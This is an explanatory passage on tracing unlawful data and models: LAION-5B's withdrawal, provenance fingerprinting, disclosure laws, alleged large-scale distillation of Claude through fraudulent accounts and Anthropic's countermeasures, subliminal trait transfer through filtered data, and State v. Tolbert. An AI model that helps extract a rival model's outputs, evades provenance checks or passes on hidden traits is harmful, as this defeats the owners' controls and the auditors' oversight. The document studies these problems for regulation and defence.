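A regulator who wants this kind of certificate has to plan for it in the order. The order could require retraining in the auditor's presence where the cost is reasonable, and complete logs of the new run. It could also require the auditor to keep the old model under seal until she has finished the audit.

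## The withdrawn LAION-5B dataset and the tracking of copies

An auditor can certify only the copies and models she has seen, and when a dataset is public, nobody knows who holds the rest. In 2022, the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, each with a caption. The index did not contain the pictures, so developers training image generators used the links to download them. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that the developers of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen disclosed training them on parts of LAION-5B, although LAION had advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study.

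In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched partly by hash, a file's fingerprint. Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images so that others can recognise them without looking at them. Thiel also used software to find suspicious pictures that were not on any list, and outside organisations confirmed that many of these showed abuse.

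LAION took the index offline on 19 December and urged everyone who had downloaded it to delete or clean their copies. It published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) explains that its staff never had to open a suspect link. In early 2023 LAION had computed a hash of every picture to stop anyone from slipping false pictures into the dataset. It later compared those hashes with about 16 million from British and Canadian child-protection organisations, and with Thiel's. The comparison matched 2,236 links, including 1,008 that Thiel had found still working.

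LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. But the bound covers only images that somebody had already reported, since matching hashes against a list can't detect new ones. Fortune (2023) gave Thiel's count as more than 3,200 suspected images, so the true number remains uncertain.

LAION also removed about 65 million other links that software had rated as almost certainly explicit and that came with suspicious keywords. People who still have the old index can compare it with the new one and delete whatever is missing. A published list of the 2,236 links alone would have been a directory of abuse material, but among the 65 million they are only about one in 29,000.

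### Copies and models that stayed in circulation

Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images, "unless you took some extraordinary measures to stop it". LAION could only ask these people to act, and there is no public record of who they were, how many deleted their files or how many ran the comparison. LAION seems to have learned from this, since it requires anyone who wants the new version to say where they work.

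Removing a link from LAION-5B does not remove the picture from the web. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* reports that when someone found their own medical records through LAION-5B, a LAION author replied that the website hosting the records was responsible. Other datasets can also link to the same pictures. One of them, CommonPool, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both came from the same crawl of the web, and LAION's clean-up did not change CommonPool.

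Websites delete pictures over time, and the links to them stop working. This protects people from new downloads, but *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that it also makes LAION-5B impossible to reproduce in full. An investigator who wants to know what a model was trained on in 2022 can't rely on the links, so she needs the hashes or a copy that someone kept despite the request to delete it.

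Withdrawing the index did not change the models already trained on it. Thiel praised the cleaned version but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford had identified an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit pictures. It stayed on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, until the company Runway removed it the day before the cleaned index appeared. A researcher had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still available, but Runway called the removal a planned retirement of unmaintained research models.

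By then many people had copies, and some had trained them further. In a case study published by Partnership on AI (2024), the child-safety group Thorn reported that offenders still mostly used models built on an early version of Stable Diffusion. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) also describes older models, trained without any filtering for abuse images, as readily available.

Two studies from 2026 measured how well harmful image models survive a ban. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found 23,947 models on eight sharing sites that their makers advertised for purposes those sites restrict, mostly sexual pictures. About 41% had copies on other sites, and 12% were still available after the site that first hosted them had banned them. When one large site tightened its rules in April 2025, a large number of models moved to an archive the next day. *From Celebrities to Anyone*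 (2026) looked at models for making fake nude pictures that users of the forum 4chan had shared through an archive. The original host had deleted 63% of them at least once, but all of those could still be downloaded. This figure is much higher than the 12% in *Monet* because people use an archive largely to get what other sites have removed. Neither figure applies to withdrawn models in general, since few people would bother to copy an unpopular one.

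Models trained on LAION-5B can differ greatly in how much unlawful material they were trained on. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) warns about PLIP, a medical model trained on 32,000 of the dataset's images without rigorous filtering. A random sample of that size would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the 2,236 links, and medical images are far from a random sample. A model trained on a random 500 million images would have had about 190 of the links in its training data. An order against every model trained on LAION-5B would apply equally to both models despite this difference.

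### Face datasets after their withdrawal

Researchers have a longer record of what happened to two datasets withdrawn in 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrity photographs, and DukeMTMC was video of people on Duke University's campus. Their creators took them down after critics objected to how the data had been collected and how others were using it.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), read about a fifth of the papers that cited each dataset or something made from it. In papers published in 2020, the year after the withdrawal, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. Scaling up to all the papers suggests roughly 270 and 365 uses. These figures are minimums, because they could not find every derived dataset and did not count uses outside published research. In a separate post, *Facial recognition datasets are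 being widely used despite being taken down*, they reported at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal.

Most of this use was through derivatives. The researchers could no longer find the original Duke videos, but two derived datasets still contained images from them. The original MS-Celeb-1M was still available on two public sites, and there were also five derived datasets and 20 online repositories of models trained on it. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research, but 18 of the repositories offered their models under licences that permitted commercial use. One developer wrote in an online discussion that nearly everyone assumed dataset licences did not apply to models trained on the data, "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did".

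The creators did little to discourage this. Microsoft said it had removed the dataset because the research challenge was over, and the official page displayed filler text. A creator of the Duke dataset apologised for breaking research-ethics rules, but not through any official channel. A student who downloaded a derived version in 2020 might never have learned about the problems.

*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. But the researchers looked for projects by searching for the dataset's name, first on GitHub, where they found none, and then on Google. These searches would miss any project that doesn't name its training data, so the drop may be due as much to the search method as to any change in behaviour.

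### Keeping a record of descent

Data lineage is the record of where data came from and which datasets, models and outputs people made from it. Hashes are its simplest part. An ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, and developers routinely resize pictures before training. Child-protection organisations therefore also use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which stay similar when a picture is resized or lightly edited. Ordinary hashes have the same weakness with model files. If a sharing site blocks a banned model's hash, anyone can round the model's weights to four bits and upload a file with a different hash.

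A manifest lists a dataset's files with their hashes, sources and licences. A company can use it to check whether a particular picture was in its collection, but only if everyone who filters or merges the collection passes on an updated manifest. Often they publish only the resulting files, without a manifest.

A training log is the best evidence that a given file went into a given model, but it stays inside the company and ends when the company releases the model. It can also miss indirect influence. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), developers have used a LAION model that scores how attractive pictures are to select images for internal corporate datasets. The scoring model affects what the next model learns without passing any files to it.

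Content credentials work on individual pictures, videos and documents. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed, a camera or editing program attaches a signed statement of how it made the file and which earlier files it used. The signature reveals later tampering. But a screenshot of the file does not include the statement, many websites strip it from uploads, and it does not carry over into the weights of a model trained on the file.

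These gaps multiply along a chain. In the benefits-office example, the claimants' files pass from the office to the vendor's logs, then into a training set, a model, a specialised product and finally a customer's adapted version of it. If each of these five hand-offs has a 90% chance of being logged, independently of the others, the chance of a complete record is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

or 59%. Out of 1,000 such chains, about 410 would have a gap somewhere. For 95% of chains to be complete, the companies would have to log about 99% of hand-offs. The chance is higher if one careful company handles all five steps, because its logs probably succeed or fail together.

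Actual records are much less than 90% complete. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier study's finding that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face list no parent. Some of those models have no parent to list. But if people logged only 40% of hand-offs, a chain of five hand-offs would be fully recorded about 1% of the time.

### Inferring a model's ancestry without records

Investigators can fill some gaps by comparing the models themselves. Further training usually changes weights only slightly, so a descendant's weights still closely resemble its parent's. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reads a sample of weights from the same positions in two models and treats each sample as a list of numbers. One of its measures is cosine similarity:

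similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a and b are the two lists, and a list's length is the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. Identical lists score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. A compressed copy of the language model Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. So the rounding that prevents a hash match hardly affects this test.

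Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models with documented origins, comparing each with eight possible parents. It identified the correct parent in all 13 cases where there was one, and produced no false matches in the other 107 comparisons. The result is impressive, but the sample is small. The true rate of false matches could still be almost 3%, and even a 1% rate would mean about 29,000 wrongly matched models on a site that hosts 2.9 million.

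The tool can also estimate how much each source model contributed to a merged model, which is made by averaging the weights of several others. In one test, its estimates came within 0.011 of the published proportions. A regulator could use it to learn that an unlawful model makes up, say, 30% of a merged one, though an order covering anything made "in part" from the unlawful model would apply at any percentage.

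A dispute in 2025 showed why investigators also need a baseline for unrelated models. An anonymous group reported a 0.927 correlation between patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and suggested that Huawei had copied Alibaba's model. Huawei denied it. People argued over the number for days until someone showed that unrelated pairs usually score between 0.3 and 0.7.

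Heavy further training makes the comparison harder. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that two older weight-based measures fell clearly for some models trained this way, while its own method still scored close to 1. In *AttnDiff*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how models direct their attention within a prompt when small edits make it contradictory. Related models scored above 0.98 and unrelated families below 0.22.

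All of these methods need access to the model's internals. When a company offers its model only as an online service, an investigator can compare its answers with those of other models instead. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent random, hard-to-predict fragments of text to a suspect model and a possible parent, and counted how often both chose the same next token. They also compared the suspect with a set of unrelated control models. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 45% of prompts and with no control on more than 30%, the higher agreement is unlikely to be due to chance.

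The test found 80–90% of the true descendants when it used 3,000 prompts for each model, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. Suppose a banned model has 200 descendants. If the test finds 85% of them and 92% of its positive results are correct, the regulator identifies 170, misses 30 and wrongly flags about 15 other models. Positive results were almost always correct when the investigator already suspected a particular parent, as a regulator with a deletion order would.

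Using more prompts lets the test find more descendants, but it also makes the test sensitive to resemblances between models that merely learned from similar data. Poor controls are a bigger problem. With only four controls picked at random from a varied collection, fewer than 10% of accusations were correct. The tested models were also small, with at most 4 billion weights, and nobody had tried to disguise them. Bin Adil and Aamir also acknowledge that deliberate evasion can defeat methods like theirs. Comparing weights can't reveal that a model was trained from scratch on another's outputs, because its weights are entirely new.

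Real models may have several ancestors, so *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that returns a list of possible ancestors instead of a single parent. The user sets the confidence level for the list including every true ancestor. The researchers tested the method on 455 language models.

Investigators can still make these comparisons after a company has destroyed the parent model, if they saved a little information about it first. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprint takes up about 1.5 megabytes, and the behavioural test requires only the parent's answers to a fixed set of prompts. A regulator could require a company to hand over both before it deletes the model, and use them to look for descendants for years afterwards.

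The comparisons only connect one model to another. To find the first model trained on an unlawful dataset, a regulator must rely on membership inference, which often fails, or on what developers disclose.

### What developers now have to publish

Developers used to voluntarily disclose more about their training data. Stability AI named LAION as a source for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* points out that the company's description of a 2024 version mentions only varied data, some synthetic and some public and filtered. Two laws now require more disclosure than that.

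The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. In the European Commission's template, providers name the large public datasets they used. For pages they collected from the web, they list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content, though smaller companies list fewer. Providers also state whether they trained on their customers' data, and name any general-purpose model they adapted to make the new one.

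California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems offered to Californians and released or substantially modified since 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that gives the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points and when the data was collected. They must also disclose whether the data includes personal information or copyrighted works and whether they bought or licensed the data.

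Both laws would have helped in December 2023, when the only public list of models trained on LAION-5B relied on developers' voluntary disclosures. A regulator could now probably find many such models from the summaries, but would not learn which of the 5.85 billion links a company had used, or whether they included any of the 2,236 links.

The summaries would be nearly useless for the claimants' 1,000 files, because the vendor could comply by stating that it trained on customers' data, without naming the benefits office. Clarifai would not have had to publish anything about its age-and-race service, which was neither a general-purpose nor a generative model.

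Neither law therefore produces enough detail to carry out a deletion order. An engineer needs the hashes of the unlawful files, the training runs that used them, the models that started from the resulting weights, and the names of everyone who received copies. The EU's AI Office can demand more technical documentation than the public summary contains, including how a provider obtained and selected its data, but that documentation does not have to list individual files. A regulator has to request the records an engineer needs in the deletion order, and the company can supply them only if it kept them.

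## Claude's outputs used to train other companies' models

A company can reproduce much of what a rival's model does, without obtaining the rival's weights or training files, by sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. The vendor in the benefits-office example did this with its own logs. In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of doing it to Claude without permission and on a very large scale.

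Engineers call the model that supplies the answers the teacher, and the model that learns from them the student.

### How the student learns

Suppose the text so far is "The claimant's payment should" and only two next words are plausible. The teacher gives "continue" a probability of 0.7 and "stop" 0.3, while the student gives each 0.5. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

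loss = 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.236 − 0.153 ≈ 0.08 nats

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms. The loss reaches zero when the student also gives 0.7 and 0.3. The slope of the loss with respect to the student's score for "continue" is the student's probability minus the teacher's, or 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, so it raises this score and makes the student slightly more likely to write "continue".

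Customers usually see only the word the teacher picked, not its probabilities, but the student can learn from that too. If the teacher wrote "continue", the slope is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If it wrote "stop", the slope is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The teacher writes "continue" 70% of the time, so over many answers the average is

0.7 × (−0.5) + 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.2

which is the same push as before. Learning from text just takes more examples, because any single answer may push the wrong way.

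The company can throw each answer away once the student has trained on it. The student needs to retain only a slightly stronger tendency to write "continue" in similar cases. It may memorize a few answers word for word, as language models do with some books, but it can learn the tendency without doing so. A deletion mandate that covers the harvested answers and all copies could therefore leave the student unchanged. The student will also apply what it learned to claimants whose files neither model has processed before.

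### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the companies went through resellers. They mostly wanted Claude's skills in coding, using software tools and reasoning through long tasks.

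Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Early detection let Anthropic follow the campaign through to the launch of MiniMax's model and learn a lot about it, but did not prevent the launch.

In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses, in what it called the largest known attack of this kind on the company (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports a September count of more than 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba from May to July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 accounts. The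 September count may include some of the June exchanges, so the two figures should not be added together.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists Anthropic's September figures for five companies. The figures cover periods of very different lengths, so the last column of the next table gives daily averages.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
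|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its July rate, DeepSeek would have needed about four hours to match everything Anthropic attributed to it in February. Some of the growth may reflect better detection.

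On 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA (signals intelligence), CISA (cybersecurity) and the FBI, made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

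They also link specific teacher models to specific student models. Moonshot, for example, allegedly trained Kimi-K2 on data from GPT-4o and Kimi-K3 on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5. The Kimi-K3 allegation fits with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which mentions one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos model, though its overview doesn't name the company.

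But the advisory has at least two weaknesses. The agencies say that between late 2024 and mid-2025 DeepSeek used a list of American models to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. R1 had been out since January. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the dates still don't fit. The models that Moonshot allegedly distilled also include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use under a permissive licence, so it is hard to see what permission Moonshot lacked for that model.

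### Anthropic's interest and the replies

Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with all of these companies. It has also long supported US export controls on advanced chips, which would slow down its rivals, and the more distillation matters, the stronger its case for them. In February it argued that people wrongly take the rapid progress of Chinese labs as evidence that the controls have failed, when much of that progress depends on American models. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company was urging tighter controls in July and citing distillation as a reason.

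The accusations may still be true. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account records and, in some cases, what other companies had observed. It also says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers. Outsiders can't check these claims because they don't have the records. The advisory is a second source, but the agencies presumably got some of their information from the American companies.

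The best independent evidence is Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Chinese organisations were using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic ones. This supports the claim that the practice is widespread, but not Anthropic's count for any one company.

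The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported in its coverage of the February accusations that none of the three had responded publicly or to reporters. Alibaba had not answered the state-run Global Times when it published Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusation a "kick away the ladder" tactic and said that the whole industry uses distillation. EconoTimes reports that China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims "groundless and legally unsound".

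Tian is right that the technique is common. Anthropic describes distillation as legitimate and says that leading labs routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that prominent early research on reasoning models drew on Google's Gemini. Reuters notes that distillation is not illegal, but Anthropic alleges a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions through fraudulent accounts.

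Critics also object that AI labs trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. The dispute resembles *Bartz* because in both cases the objection is to how a company acquired its training material, not to the training itself. A similar settlement would let the Chinese companies pay and keep the models they trained on Claude's outputs. The main difference is that Anthropic says it trained none of its commercially released models on the pirated books, whereas the US agencies say that models already on the market were trained on outputs from American models. If so, the case for a remedy that applies to the models themselves is stronger here than in *Bartz*.

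### How much of the student comes from the teacher

Nobody outside the companies knows how good Kimi-K3 or R1 would have been without outputs from American models, and EconoTimes points out that the published figures don't measure this. An exchange count measures how much a company collected, but not how much of that it used or what it gained.

Anthropic has published one relevant experiment. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the company's defences, reports that a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's complete reasoning (the working a model writes out before its answer) scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, nearly nine points lower. Measuring the effect of distillation as a whole would also require the student's score before any of this training.

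Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. If that is accurate, at least one well-informed person thought distillation had a real benefit. Regulators might also be able to use ByteDance as a counterfactual baseline, since it would be a large Chinese developer that did not distill rival models, although it differs from Moonshot in many other ways.

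### Testing a student for a watermark

Access records prove who queried Claude, but not what anyone did with the answers. Comparing model weights won't reveal that a model was trained on Claude's outputs if its developer trained it from scratch. A watermark can help detect such training if Anthropic adds it to Claude's outputs before they are collected.

A common type of text watermark biases which tokens a model chooses. At each position, software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to split the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then slightly raises the probability of the green tokens. The split changes with each new context, so readers don't notice it. Ordinary text is about 50% green, while watermarked text might be 60%.

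A student that trains on enough of this text learns some of the same preferences, even though it has never had the key. The tester has the student write new text, uses the key to count the green tokens, and calculates how far the count is from chance:

z = (green tokens − n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

Here n is the number of tokens tested. If 5,200 of 10,000 tokens are green, z is 200 ÷ 50 = 4, and a model not trained on Claude's outputs would score that high only about once in 30,000 tests. With the same 52% share but only 1,000 tokens, z is about 1.3, which chance produces in one test out of ten. The tester should count each context only once, because a given run of tokens always produces the same split, so repeats of a stock phrase add no new evidence.

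Unlike a search for stored copies, this still works after the company has deleted every harvested answer. It resembles the marks that Sommer and colleagues wanted users to plant in their pictures, except that here the teacher model's owner plants them.

A positive result shows that the student learned from watermarked text, but not how its developer got that text. People often post chatbots' answers on the web, so a company that trained on web pages could pick up the signal innocently. The owner could get around this by using a different key for each group of suspicious accounts. A negative result is weaker evidence, since the developer may have paraphrased the answers or mixed in enough other text to make the signal undetectable. A court would want an independent expert, not a company with billions of dollars at stake, to hold the key and run the test.

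Anthropic's February attributions relied on account and network records, not on a watermark. A successful watermark test would be harder to dismiss.

### Traits that survive filtering

A company that has to account for harvested or unlawful outputs might offer to remove every answer on a forbidden subject before training. Cloud and colleagues' 2025 experiments on "subliminal learning" suggest that this may not always be enough.

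Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up and repeat much of it in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, then trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. A person reading those lists would have found nothing about animals in them, and the student never received the instruction about cats. After training, the student said "cat" much more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

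In the original experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same model or nearly the same one. A plausible explanation is that two copies of a model share the same internal connections, so training one to imitate the other's unusual number patterns can also push it towards the other's animal preferences. Other researchers found that the effect vanished if they left out the tokens on which teacher and student would have disagreed.

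Nief and colleagues found more limits. The student in these experiments usually learned through LoRA, a method that saves computation by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an add-on of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the original. The student picked up the preference for cats most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles most strongly at rank 64, with weaker effects at higher and lower ranks. It didn't pick up a preference for dolphins at all. When the researchers trained all of the student's weights, the effect disappeared.

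It also depended on the opening instruction, known as the system prompt. One student trained with a prompt that began "You are ChatGPT". It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals when given that prompt, and in 0.9% when the prompt named Qwen, its actual model.

Nief and colleagues saw the effect in two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B, but not in Llama 3.1. The earlier work had found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI trains for customers by a method it doesn't publish. Nief and colleagues conclude that the effect is a fragile way of passing on behaviour.

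On this evidence, a Chinese lab's models are unlikely to inherit hidden traits from Claude through filtered data, because they don't start from Claude's weights. Inheritance is more likely when a vendor trains its next model on the last one's outputs. Suppose the benefits vendor strips every name and case note from its logs, leaving only columns of payment amounts, and uses them to fine-tune another copy of the same model with LoRA. If the first model tended to recommend cuts, the new one might too. An auditor could easily miss this if they tested the new model with a different system prompt from the one used in training.

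### What anyone could reverse afterwards

Closing accounts is the quickest response, but it does not affect answers the accounts have already received. In February, Anthropic wrote that when it banned one account, a new one took its place. According to 许, Anthropic has since banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of the first attempt.

The defences Anthropic announced in October are meant to make the accounts less useful. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the defences have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. They mainly protect Claude's reasoning. New customers can no longer edit the earlier parts of a conversation, older Claude models can't read newer models' reasoning, and a detection system blocks attempts to extract that reasoning. Anthropic also charges for some of the requests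 it blocks, so some failed attempts cost money.

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same result as "10 to 100 times lower". At that rate, a company would need between 10 and 100 days to collect what it used to collect in one. This seriously delays extraction without completely blocking it, and the figure can't include extraction that Anthropic fails to detect. Distillers may also move to less protected models, as Anthropic warned when it asked other developers to follow its example.

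Some outside evidence suggests that the defences work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, and cites an unnamed person who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation.

The defences also have downsides for everyone else. Anthropic gave up what it called meaningful revenue, and its detection system wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests, which could still mean up to 1,000 in every million. The US agencies recommend going further and subtly altering answers to suspected distillers to make the answers less useful for training. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing it, which seems worse than an open refusal.

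All of this limits future harvesting. Money and deletion are both awkward remedies for the answers already taken. If Anthropic had been willing to sell, a court could estimate its loss from the price of a licence. But Anthropic refused to sell to these companies at any price, so the right comparison is with a world in which they had no access, and its loss would be whatever business it lost because the answers improved their models. Deleting the harvested answers wouldn't change the models already trained on them. Unlearning would also be a poor fit, since its methods are designed to remove particular facts or abilities, and these companies wanted coding and reasoning in general. The remaining options are to withdraw the models or retrain them without the answers.

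There seems to be no public order or formal demand to withdraw a distilled model. The US agencies recommend three immediate steps: detecting distillers, altering the answers they receive, and sharing information. Anthropic's February account lists similar measures. The wording the FTC used against Cambridge Analytica in 2019 would easily cover a distilled model, because the model is a "work product" that originated partly from Claude's answers. But an American order would be hard to enforce against a company in China.

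Sanctions could pressure the companies without an order against any model. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by mid-October, the US government had not put any of these developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, over distillation. The US rule of 19 November restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, which may slow their next models. But it applies whether or not a company has distilled anything, and it does not affect existing models.

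Two proposals in Congress come closest to a withdrawal, though neither had become law when Zhou wrote. The China FIREWALL Act would make federal agencies remove applications built on covered Chinese models from their systems. A section of the Senate's defence bill would stop the Defense Department from using models from ten named developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It also covers "derivative models", meaning models substantially derived from those through further training, distillation, compression or merging. "Substantially" is a more lenient test than the FTC's "in whole or in part".

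These proposals treat the Chinese models as a risk to American buyers, whether or not anyone took anything from Claude. They also show how hard it would be to withdraw a distilled model once its weights are public. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller models it had made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's answers. If R1 learned from American models, then these six also learned from them indirectly, as did anything other developers have since built on them. Even if DeepSeek took down every file, the copies on other people's computers would remain. Anthropic warned in February that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that publishing them spreads dangerous abilities beyond any government's control. A Pentagon contractor trying to obey the proposed rule would have to find out whether its supplier's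 model descends from one of these models, and often the supplier won't know either.

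## State v. Tolbert and the rules on evidence derived from an unlawful step

American judges were tracing the effects of unlawful acts long before regulators ordered companies to delete models. If police search an office illegally and find a diary that leads them to a gun, a judge has to decide whether the jury may hear about either. The answer depends on how far the taint of the illegal search extends. In State v. Tolbert, a Cleveland murder case, the chain of events included a face-recognition search.

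### A face search and a warrant

On the evening of 14 February 2024, street cameras recorded a man in a dark Adidas tracksuit shooting another man twice from behind. The victim walked home and died. In *State v. Tolbert* (2025), Judge Deena Calabrese recounts that the gunman came back a few minutes later in different trousers, apparently looking for something on the ground, and then ran towards a building at 403 East 152nd Street. The ACLU of Ohio, a civil-liberties group, says in *State v. Tolbert (amicus)* (2025) that the footage was not clear enough to identify him.

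Detectives then watched the building on live cameras. On 20 February they saw a man with the gunman's build, hairstyle, clothing and walk come from the area of number 403 and go to a shop. They sent stills from the shop's video to the Northeast Ohio Regional Fusion Center, which shares intelligence between police agencies. The center used Clearview AI, which compares a face with billions of pictures copied from the web. The search returned eight photos, including two of Qeyeon Tolbert. Detectives learned that he was on parole and recorded his address as Apartment 1 at 403 East 152nd Street.

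Because the stills came from the shop, even a perfect match could only identify the shopper. Linking him to the shooting still depended on the detectives' view that he looked and walked like the gunman.

Detective Michael Legg applied for a search warrant the same day. In paragraph 20 of his affidavit, the sworn statement of his reasons, he wrote that police had "received an identification" of the suspect through the fusion center, and he gave the parole address. He didn't mention Clearview, facial recognition or the other people in the results. He also left out the report's disclaimer that investigators were to treat the results as leads and verify them independently, and that the results were "not intended or permitted to be used as admissible evidence" in court or in any court filing.

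A judge signed the warrant. The next day, officers found a 9 mm pistol, a black Adidas tracksuit and several phones in the apartment, and arrested Tolbert there. A grand jury indicted him on 13 counts, including aggravated murder.

Clearview sells its service to police as a way of finding leads, so the search itself was probably an authorized use. The dispute is over what Legg did with the result.

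### Two suppression orders and two appeals

Tolbert's lawyers found the disclaimer when prosecutors gave them the Clearview results, and asked the trial court to suppress everything from the apartment. In January 2025 the judge agreed, giving his reasons in a single paragraph from the bench. He called the mention of parole "a little poison" and compared the fusion center to an anonymous informant whose source admitted the information was unreliable.

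Prosecutors appealed. In their filing, quoted in The Record, they said the judge had "destroyed any reasonable possibility of effectively prosecuting the charge". This may not be a candid estimate of their chances, since Ohio's rules require prosecutors to certify something very similar before appealing a suppression order.

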